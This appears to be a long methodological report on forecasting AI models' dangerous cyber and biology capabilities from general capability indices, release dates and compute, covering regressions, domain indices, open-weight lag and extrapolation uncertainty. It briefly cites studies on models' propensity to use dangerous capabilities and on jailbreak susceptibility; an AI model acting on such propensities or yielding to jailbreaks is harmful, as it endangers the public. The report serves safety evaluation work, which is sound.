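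The correlations would be lower among similar models. The 26 models ranged from Qwen 1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and a model with half a billion parameters does worse at nearly everything. If the correlation is 0.86 over the full range, it should be about 0.64 among models with half the spread in general ability, and 0.39 among models with a quarter of the spread. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields, and it gives a similar warning about these results. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises all such figures. A general index is likely to be much less useful for comparing a new frontier model with its closest rivals than the table suggests.

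WMDP also tests only knowledge, and a dangerous capability usually requires a model to do something with that knowledge. Nobody seems to have published a regression of biology or cyber danger evaluations on a general index. The closest results concern other long tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) measured how far AI systems improved over repeated rounds of physical tasks. Ranking six systems by their average public capability score gave the same order as ranking them by their best results after 17 rounds. For every pair of systems, a regression fitted without that pair correctly predicted which of the two would reach a set level first. However, six systems are too few to show how often such predictions fail.

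A general index is a poor predictor of a model's tendency to act dangerously. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet had a very high rating but a much lower tendency to use dangerous capabilities than most of the models rated above it. In the study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between general capability and resistance to attack.

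The regression therefore needs to use ability alone as its outcome, or the index will seem to be a poor predictor. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and separately scored their knowledge, their defences and the harm in their answers. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their defences. External filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests to some models. An evaluator who counted those dropped requests as failures would record a capable model as harmless.

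### How much one number leaves out

Using a single index assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension. *One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Yiven Zhu, tested this on 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval (economically valuable tasks) and Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), imitate paid professional work or tool use. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

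Factor analysis was used to test whether the scores reflect separate abilities. This method is related to principal component analysis but models only the variation the benchmarks share. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Under a rule set before the analysis, a factor counted only if it was stronger than one produced by random data of the same size. Only one factor met this rule, so the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

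The other test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. The table shows how well this worked on average for the four economic benchmarks.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |
| Three factors plus other model covariates | 80% |

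Predictions from three factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than predictions from the single average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. They were more accurate on all four economic benchmarks and seven of the other eight, though the interval for one economic benchmark included zero. The advantage held with two to five factors. It reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less accurately overall. Each prediction of an economic score could also use the other three economic benchmarks, so the test does not show how well academic scores alone would have done.

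The two tests disagree because, with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite strong to stand out from chance, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. For most purposes the single average loses little. In the last row of the table, the extra covariates added nothing once the benchmark scores were included. If danger evaluations behave like the economic benchmarks, the slopes on compute and release date in the danger regression should shrink towards zero when an analyst adds a good set of benchmark scores.

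Model scale explains part of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns studied an older leaderboard of open models, where one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with the number of parameters. Controlling for scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date similarly explains part of the general factor among the newer models in Zhu's data.

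### Ordinary in general, exceptional in one field

A single index of general ability misses some of the variation in specific skills, which matters more for estimating danger than for most uses of a leaderboard. Suppose general ability and skill in a hazardous field are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.86. A model of exactly average general ability then has a 0.6% chance of being in the top tenth for the hazardous skill. If the correlation is 0.68, the chance is 4%. Among several hundred such models, a couple would be in the top tenth at the higher correlation, and a dozen or more at the lower one.

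Some models specialise. The index of Ho and colleagues predicted scores well on most benchmarks with many results, but Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. A rule that exempted models with a low ECI from testing would therefore miss a small model trained on virology papers.

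The hierarchical regression captures this kind of specialisation in its family and model effects, so a developer's earlier models can reveal it. The regression cannot identify a developer's first specialised model in advance, because the general index does not distinguish it from an ordinary model with the same score.

### An index for one field

An index built from tests in the hazardous field can supply the missing information. The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI builds a separate Cyber ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It first refits the whole index with 34 extra cyber benchmarks to put the cyber tests' difficulties and slopes on the same scale as the others. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

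A model with a Cyber ECI of 155 and a general ECI of 145 therefore does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 155. An analyst can use the index to identify a model that stands out, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. But the rescaling gives every field the same overall rate of progress as the general index, so an analyst cannot use the index to tell whether cyber skills are growing faster than general ability.

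Converting published results into usable scores takes some judgement. The first version of the index, from June 2026, included ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws that a model must use to run its own code. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch AI also accepted benchmarks with different rules for success. Most use a model's average success on a single attempt, while OpenAI's simulated networks require only one success in 16 attempts. The estimated difficulty of each benchmark accounts for such differences as long as every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark.

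That version mostly tested how well models exploit known flaws, so it only indirectly measures their skill at discovering new ones. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve.

An analyst does not have to choose between the two indices. With G_m for the general index and K_m for the cyber index, the regression can include both:

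logit(p_m) = a + b·G_m + c·(K_m − G_m)

If c is zero, the cyber scores add nothing, and if c equals b, the general index cancels out and leaves only the cyber index. The invented record gave a slope of 0.14 on the general index and a probability of about 15% at an ECI of 145. If c is 0.10, a model that scores 145 on both indices stays at about 15%, while one with the same general ECI and a Cyber ECI of 155 rises to 32%.

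The cyber index should replace the general one entirely only when the outcome is itself a cyber capability, the new model has results on many cyber benchmarks, and c is close to b in the data. Epoch AI calculates a domain index from as few as two benchmarks, and with so few, the gap between the indices may be mostly noise. The general index is also available sooner, since developers usually run general benchmarks first. For biology, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as the ECI. Its dashboard covers nine model companies and more than a dozen measures.

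### The problem of units

Critics object that capability has no natural unit, so going from 120 to 130 on the ECI may not be the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. The spacing comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Other measures of progress have very different spacing. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

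Within the range of the data, this hardly matters, because any scale that puts the models in the same order can give similar predictions. For example, logistic regression fits the 60 results in the invented record about equally well with the ECI or with a scale that doubles every 15 ECI points.

| ECI score | Probability using the ECI | Probability using the doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 10% | 8% |
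| 150 | 26% | 25% |
| 160 (beyond the record) | 58% | 83% |

At a score of 160, the choice of unit changes the estimate by 25 percentage points, and nothing in the record could settle which unit is right. An analyst who has to predict beyond the tested models should report the estimate in more than one unit.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise benchmark scores without improving a model much in other ways, by training on similar questions or on the test itself. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If the practice inflates such a model's ECI by 3 points, the invented regression would give it a probability of 26% instead of the correct 18%.

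The errors do not cancel out if tuned models also make up much of the record, because the regression would then associate an ECI of 150 with too little danger and underestimate the danger of a model that reached 150 without such tuning. Adding a covariate for open weights removes the average difference between open-weight and closed-weight models, but not the differences within each group.

Epoch AI limits the problem by running many tests itself and by including independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. Zhang and colleagues also propose comparing results across benchmarks to detect scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. Contamination may distort the distances between models more than their rankings. In a related study cited by Zhu, of a price index based on benchmark scores, removing the suspect benchmarks left the ranking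 of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year.

### Predicting a test from itself

A high correlation between an index and a danger evaluation means little if the index is calculated partly from that evaluation. Epoch AI notes that the ECI correlates strongly with nearly all of its benchmarks, which is expected because the ECI is calculated from them.

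This circularity can have a large effect. If an index is the plain average of k unrelated tests with equal variance, its correlation with any one of them is 1/√k, even though none of the tests predicts another. The correlation is 0.71 with two tests and 0.26 with 15.

Using the general ECI to predict cyber danger carries little risk of circularity because it contains so few cyber tests. The risk is greater with the Cyber ECI, whose first version included AISI's hacking exercises and simulated networks, along with the cyber benchmarks that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model might have reached its High threshold. A regression of OpenAI's ratings on the Cyber ECI would therefore partly use those benchmark results to predict ratings that depend on them. It would look accurate on past models but do worse on a new model that had not yet been tested.

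The remedy is to remove the outcome's tests from the index and recalculate it for every model before fitting the regression. Zhu's hidden-benchmark test does this, and also keeps the models being predicted out of the factor analysis. Near-copies of the outcome's tests need to be removed too, because a capture-the-flag exercise left in the index will predict another capture-the-flag exercise much better than it predicts a real attack.

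### When more capable models do worse

Every regression so far has assumed that danger rises with general ability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models can be worse at forecasting. Models with ECI scores from 114 to 155 forecast quantities in a strategy game, such as an empire's treasury or territory. Each model gave a range of possible values, and the score depended on the whole range. The rank correlation between ECI and forecast quality was +0.67 for the nearest forecasts and −0.42 (interval −0.72 to −0.02) for the most distant ones.

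The more capable models detected accelerating growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so their forecasts were much too high when the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues confirmed this with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, where the correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar fall. The reversal also appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, but not in influenza data, where outbreaks grew less explosively.

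The sign also depended on how the researchers scored the forecasts. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, models with a higher ECI did better (+0.45), because such questions don't penalise a forecast for being too high by a factor of a thousand. Danger evaluations could give conflicting results in a similar way. A model that takes risks may have an advantage if the evaluation scores only whether it eventually breaks into a network, but may not if the attempt ends at the first alarm.

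Most of the dangerous tasks require the same skills as general benchmarks, so a reversal is probably uncommon, and the WMDP results show none for hazardous knowledge. But partial pooling could hide one. In the earlier example, the average slope across domains was 0.12 per ECI point, with a spread of 0.03. If the biology tests alone gave a slope of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the pooled estimate for biology would still be about +0.09. An analyst should look at each domain's slope before pooling, and widen the assumed spread if one has the opposite sign.

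## Release date as a predictor, and relations that change over time

Release date is the easiest covariate to obtain, but it only stands in for larger training runs, better algorithms and more post-training.

Comparing models with similar training compute shows how much of the progress over time comes from factors other than compute. The table lists three open-weight models from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and includes METR's time horizons for software tasks.

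| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 18 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 54 minutes |

Compute rose by 40% over those 17 months, while the horizon grew 24-fold. Adding the release date to a regression on compute accounts for most of the difference, but an analyst can't tell from the date whether better algorithms or better post-training produced it.

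### Strong models, small models and open models

Release date predicts ECI well for models at the frontier. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they came out. For a new record-holder released on 2 April 2026, the line gave a 90% prediction interval of 156 to 164.

On that same day Google released Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model with an ECI of 142.4, about the level that OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024. The 13 models from April 2026 in Epoch AI's table range from 142 to 162, and the frontier takes well over a year to rise that much. Even one developer's releases can differ widely, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, in April and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 143.6, twelve days later. A regression on date alone can't separate a model on the frontier line that April from Gemma 4, though the invented regression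 used earlier gives the first a 56% chance of being dangerous and the second 11%.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have consistently trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 (June 2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

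A regression can give open-weight models their own intercept:

logit(p_m) = a + g·O_m + b·D_m

Here O_m is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 otherwise, and D_m is the release date in years. The lag in years is −g/b. With frontier growth of 14 ECI points a year and the invented slope of 0.14 per point, b is about 2, so a lag of 4 to 7 months gives a g of roughly −0.7 to −1.2. If a closed frontier model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a leading open-weight model released the same day has a 34% chance with a 4-month lag and a 24% chance with a 7-month lag.

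Leaving out the group term also distorts the slope on date. Suppose open-weight models make up 20% of the record in one year and 80% in the next, the coefficient g for open-weight models is −1, and the yearly slope b is 2. The average logit rises by only 1.4 because the mix of models has changed, and a regression without the group term gives 1.4 as the yearly slope.

A single intercept may not be enough for all domains. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months, and Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of four months.

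The lag can also widen abruptly. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, due for open-weight release in late July, was the next test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models.

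Analysts should record the gap in ability as well as the lag in months, because the lag can change while the gap stays the same. If the frontier's cyber horizon doubles every eight months, a model with half that horizon is eight months behind. If the doubling time falls to five months, the same gap is a lag of five months. The lag also depends on whether models are compared at equal tokens or equal spending. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the gap would probably be smaller at equal spending. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a lag between release dates is also different from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute, or to use it in an attack.

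### Covariates that rise together

Among frontier models, training compute and general ability have both risen closely with release date. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, date accounts for about 98% of the variation in ECI, a correlation of 0.99. Some of this correlation comes from how the models were selected, since each had to beat the previous record. The correlation is weaker across a wider set of models, and in *One Capability or Many?* date accounted for only half of the variation in the general factor.

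Covariates this closely related are called collinear. The regression can estimate their combined effect well, but it can't tell how much belongs to each. Take two covariates with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. In an ordinary linear regression,

standard error of (b₁ − b₂) / standard error of (b₁ + b₂) = √((1 + r)/(1 − r))

In a linear regression on two standardized covariates, the sum of the coefficients, b₁ + b₂, determines the prediction for an AI model that is high on both covariates, and the difference, b₁ − b₂, matters for a model that is high on one and low on the other. The standard error of the difference is 3 times that of the sum when the correlation between the covariates is 0.8, about 6 times at 0.95 and about 14 times at 0.99. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way.

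The table shows three regressions that would be hard to tell apart using a record of frontier models. Each has an intercept of −1, and both covariates are measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Slope on index | Slope on date | Late, strong model (both +1) | Late, weak model (index −1, date +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 73% |

A developer with a new frontier model can use any of the three predictors. But Gemma 4's release date and index give different estimates, so the estimated probability that it is dangerous depends almost entirely on which one the analyst happens to have.

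Adding more frontier models would barely help separate the slopes. At a correlation of 0.99, estimating the difference between two slopes as precisely as their sum takes about 199 times as many models. A few models off the main path would help far more, such as small recent ones or large ones that scored poorly for their size. Evaluators who skip small models because they look harmless lose the results that would separate the slopes. Dropping date from the regression doesn't avoid the problem, because doing so assumes the first row of the table.

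### What date means once ability is held fixed

The meaning of the slope on release date depends on the other predictors in the regression. If date is the only predictor, the slope measures all growth in danger over time. If compute is added, it measures the growth that comes from better algorithms and post-training, as in the comparison of Qwen2 and Kimi. If the general index is added too, it measures how much more dangerous newer models are than older ones with the same compute and general ability.

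For example, o1 and Gemma 4 have nearly the same ECI but came out more than 15 months apart. The invented regression gives both an 11% chance of being dangerous. If danger at a fixed ECI rises by 0.5 logits a year, Gemma 4's chance is 18%.

The analyst shouldn't assume a sign for that slope. It could be positive because developers increasingly train models on long coding tasks, which may improve hacking ability more than it raises the index. It could be negative if developers remove hazardous material from training data, or if newer models' benchmark scores are more inflated.

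METR's time horizons allow a rough check for software skills. Six models in Epoch AI's table have an ECI between 145.8 and 147.1 in its latest scores. Their horizons were 77 minutes for o4-mini and 91 for o3 (both April 2025), 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 110 for Grok 4 (July), 122 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) and 54 for Kimi K2 Thinking (November). They show no visible trend with date, but a trend would be hard to detect over only seven months when the horizons vary more than threefold.

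### New models, a new relation or a new test

A regression fitted to old models can go wrong on new ones for three different reasons, and each needs a different response.

| What has changed | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The covariate values | No model in Epoch AI's table had an ECI above 160 before April 2026 | Compare the new model's covariates with the record |
| The relation | The same compute gave a 2-minute horizon in 2024 and a 54-minute one in 2025 | Run old and new models with equal covariates on the same test |
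| The test | Evaluators raise the token budget or add better tools | Run the old models again on the new version of the test |

When a regression is applied to new covariate values, which statisticians call covariate shift, it may still be correct, but nobody has checked it there. If the relation itself changes, which is called nonstationarity, the old coefficients are wrong. Whether a relation is stationary depends on the covariates in it. The relation between compute and horizon clearly changed between Qwen2 and Kimi, while the relation between ECI and horizon may have changed very little.

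Changes to a test can look like rapid progress by the models. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) measured a 50% horizon of 6 minutes on hacking tasks for the best models in mid-2025. The follow-up by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, put the best models of February 2026 at just over 3 hours. Together, these figures imply a doubling about every seven weeks, whereas Peters found a doubling time of roughly five months within his own data. But the first study gave models one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, while the second used professional testers and a broader set of tasks. Peters also thinks the original horizons may be too low because many of the human times were those of the fastest competition teams.

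Token budgets matter nearly as much. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model had ten million tokens per task instead of two million. That increase equals ten months of progress at the study's recent rate of growth. An analyst who mixes results from both budgets should include the budget as a covariate.

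Detecting contamination requires fresh tasks. Rerunning old models will not reveal it, because they may never have seen the leaked questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured it significantly below Opus 4.6 on its own private software benchmark.

### Four ways to let the relation change

The simplest option is a break at some date t₀, after which the slope changes by c:

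logit(p_m) = a + b·D_m + c·max(0, D_m − t₀)

The last term is zero before the break and grows steadily afterwards, so the line bends without jumping. This adds two parameters. If the analyst chooses t₀ by searching for the best fit, some date will usually seem to improve the fit even if the trend never changed, so the test for a break has to account for the search.

An era effect attaches the change to a kind of model instead of a date. Let R_m be 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others:

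logit(p_m) = a + d·R_m + (b + e·R_m)·D_m

Reasoning models now have their own level and slope, which suits a period when developers were releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model (ECI 137.6), two months after the far stronger o1 (142.7). However, someone has to decide which models count as reasoning models, and Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5. An era's effect also cannot be estimated until models from that era are released.

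Slopes can instead drift a little every quarter, following a random walk:

b_q = b_(q−1) + η_q, with η_q ~ Normal(0, κ²)

If κ is zero, the slope never changes, and if κ is very large, each quarter's slope is estimated almost separately. This option needs no break date, and its uncertainty grows with time. Suppose the slope on ECI is 0.14 and κ is 0.01 per quarter. After a year the slope has drifted by about 0.02 (0.01 × √4), which shifts the logit by 0.4 for a model 20 points above the average. But a few dozen danger evaluations are barely enough to estimate κ, so the prior largely determines how quickly older data lose influence.

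Finally, the analyst can keep the original equation and give old models less weight:

w_m = (1/2)^(age of model m / h)

The fit multiplies each model's log-likelihood by w_m, so a model's influence halves every h years. This weighting takes one line of code, but it discards information about every part of the relation, including parts that never changed. With 20 tested models a year for three years and a half-life of six months, the 60 models estimate an average about as precisely as 28 equally weighted ones would. The old, weak models that determine the lower end of the curve lose the most influence.

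### How much of the past to use

Using only recent models is a cruder form of down-weighting, and it shows the trade-off clearly. Suppose danger rose by 1 logit a year until 18 months ago and has risen by 2 logits a year since. Evaluators test 20 models a year, which scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1 logit. An analyst who fits one straight line to a recent window gets these estimates of the current slope:

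| Window | Models | Average estimate (truth 2.0) | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 20 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 18 months | 30 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 years | 40 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 3 years | 60 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 4 years | 80 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The last column combines bias and standard error as the square root of the sum of their squares. The six-month window has no bias, but its estimate is too noisy to be useful and could easily show danger falling. The four-year window gives a precise estimate, with a bias large enough to make it badly wrong. The two-year window is best here, even though it includes six months of outdated models, because the extra data reduce the total error more than the small bias increases it.

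In practice nobody knows when the break came, so the analyst has to choose the window by testing how well each candidate predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which is to fit each candidate to the early data, score its predictions for the following six months, add one more observation and repeat.

### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

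Epoch AI looked for a date when the record ECI score began rising at a different rate. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it used the 17 that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The statistical support is moderate. The bent line scored better than a straight one on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, in 90% of resampled datasets, and on a stricter criterion in about 80%. The speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and the 90% interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but the date is evidently harder to estimate from real data.

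The later report compared eight curves, including smoothly accelerating ones, on four measures. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

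The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that reasoning models seem to have come too late to be the cause, since the break fitted to METR's data fell in February or March 2024 and the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out that September. But a jump in September could produce roughly the break dates that both analyses found, because a bent line cannot jump and has to represent a sudden rise as an earlier bend. Epoch AI's latest line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets its line for other models in about February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The post's other objection, that several models without chain-of-thought reasoning also lie on the faster trend, is harder to answer.

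The Lyptus study found a similar change in hacking. It combined seven existing benchmarks into 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a doubling time of 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019, and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The 9.8-month figure includes the recent models, so the earlier rate must have been slower. The doubling time before 2024 works out at a year or slightly more, given a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and three hours for the latest models. However, this estimate is based on only three early models, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only ones Clark lists from before 2024.

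The break's effect on a danger regression depends on whether it changed the relation between date and ECI or the relation between ECI and danger. With the invented slope of 0.14 logits per ECI point, growth of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it corresponds to 1.2 and 2.2 logits a year. Two years after the break, a regression on date alone that kept the old slope would be 2 logits too low, enough to report 12% when the true probability is 50%. A regression on the ECI would need no correction, provided the same ECI still implied the same danger, because the ECI scores would already reflect the faster growth.

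### Could the measurements share a fault?

The ECI, METR's horizons and the Lyptus horizons all sped up at about the same time, but they are only partly independent evidence of an acceleration. All three cover largely the same models from the same few developers, all lean towards programming or similar work, and Lyptus borrowed METR's method. Developers also choose what to train on partly by looking at benchmarks, so a common push towards test-like tasks would raise all three measures at once.

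A fault in the time scale could make horizons appear to accelerate, but it would not explain their fast growth since late 2024. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving model would pass through that range quickly. METR's record was in that range through most of 2023 and 2024. Growth should then have slowed once horizons passed half an hour, but the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months.

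Larger token budgets may also have contributed to the faster recent trend, since reasoning models spend far more tokens on a problem. But they can't easily explain the Lyptus result, which comes from a fixed budget of two million tokens. A fixed budget limits the newest models most, so a larger one would probably have made the recent trend steeper. AISI, which also caps tokens, has shortened its estimate of the cyber doubling time from 8 months to 4.7.

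The best evidence for a narrower reading comes from WeirdML, the only measure that showed no acceleration. It tests models on writing machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. A single straight line fitted its results best, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the measures that did show acceleration cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

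If that is the explanation, the speed-up is real for those skills and may be much weaker elsewhere. Hacking is one of the fast-improving skills because a captured flag or a working exploit is easy to verify automatically, but practical laboratory biology probably isn't. An analyst should therefore estimate the era effect separately for each domain, with partial pooling between them, and be cautious about applying the cyber estimate to biology.

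## Predicting beyond the observed range

Estimating the danger of a model that hasn't been trained yet takes two steps. The first is an index forecast, which estimates the model's score on a capability index from its expected release date and, if known, its planned compute. The second uses a danger curve, the regression described earlier, to convert that score into an estimate of danger. Both steps usually require extrapolating beyond the data, because the next frontier model will come out later than every model in the record and will probably score higher.

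Either step can be wrong while the other is right. In a new invented record, the danger curve has a logit of −2 at an index of 150, a success rate of 12% on a set of cyber tasks, and rises by 0.1 per index point. If the best index is now 150 and grows by 15 points a year, next year's leading model will score 165, and the curve predicts a success rate of 38%. If growth doubles, the leading model will score 180, and the same curve predicts 73%.

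Progress in AI capabilities may already have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had recently improved roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI systems doing AI research.

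The uncertainty from the two steps adds up approximately as

variance of the logit ≈ b²σ² + s²

where b is the slope of the danger curve, σ is the standard error of the index forecast and s is the standard error of the danger curve's own prediction. With b at 0.1, σ at 6 index points and s at 0.92, the total standard error is 1.10. Once the developer has trained the model and run general benchmarks, it knows the index fairly well, and the standard error drops to little more than 0.92. No analysis of older models can remove the first term sooner, because it depends on training runs that haven't happened and methods that nobody has found yet.

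The developer can also check the danger curve at that point by running the danger evaluation and comparing the result with the measured index. Suppose the forecast was 38% and the new model passes 62% of the tasks. If its index is 175, the danger curve was right and the index forecast was too low. If its index is 165, the index forecast was right, and either the curve has bent or this model is unusual for its score. The check needs a test hard enough for the new model, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

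### Why the usual interval barely widens

Suppose the invented record has 30 models with a mean index of 130 and a standard deviation of 12. The between-model spread τ is 0.8, and the tests are long enough for sampling noise to be negligible. For a new model with index x, the textbook formula is

prediction variance = τ²(1 + 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of models, and Sxx, the sum of the squared distances of their indices from the mean, is 29 × 12², or 4,176. The 1 in the bracket accounts for the new model's departure from the line. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the mean.

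The standard error is about 0.85 at an index of 150, 0.92 at 165, and only 1.19 at 200, which is far beyond any tested model. It grows slowly because thirty models determine a straight line quite well and the formula is based on the assumption that the line continues.

The three curves below are identical up to an index of 150, the highest in the record, and have different shapes above it. The last column uses a standard error of 0.92 for all three.

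| Danger curve beyond 150 | Estimated success rate at 165 | Chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flattens | 12% | 2% |
| Keeps its slope of 0.1 | 38% | 30% |
| Doubles its slope to 0.2 | 73% | 86% |

All three fit the 30 models equally well, so we can't choose between them by testing them on those models. The curve might flatten if the remaining tasks need a skill that the index doesn't measure, or steepen if developers start training directly on similar tasks.

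The usual 95% interval around the straight line runs from 8% to 80% at an index of 165 and includes the other two estimates. It includes them only because the models in this record vary so much around the line. With a τ of 0.3, the interval would run from 23% to 55% and exclude both. A record in which models stay close to the line therefore gives a narrower interval, even though it contains no more information about what happens past 150.

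### Four growth curves for METR's data

The index forecast has the same weakness. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results behind METR's time horizons with a Bayesian model. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes people, and each AI model has an ability that depends on its release date plus an individual effect. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic means faster than exponential growth, a power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off.

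The four curve shapes predicted left-out results about equally well and were about equally well calibrated. The table shows when each curve would reach a 50% chance of success on very long tasks, with 95% intervals.

| Growth curve | Tasks that take a person one month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
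| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

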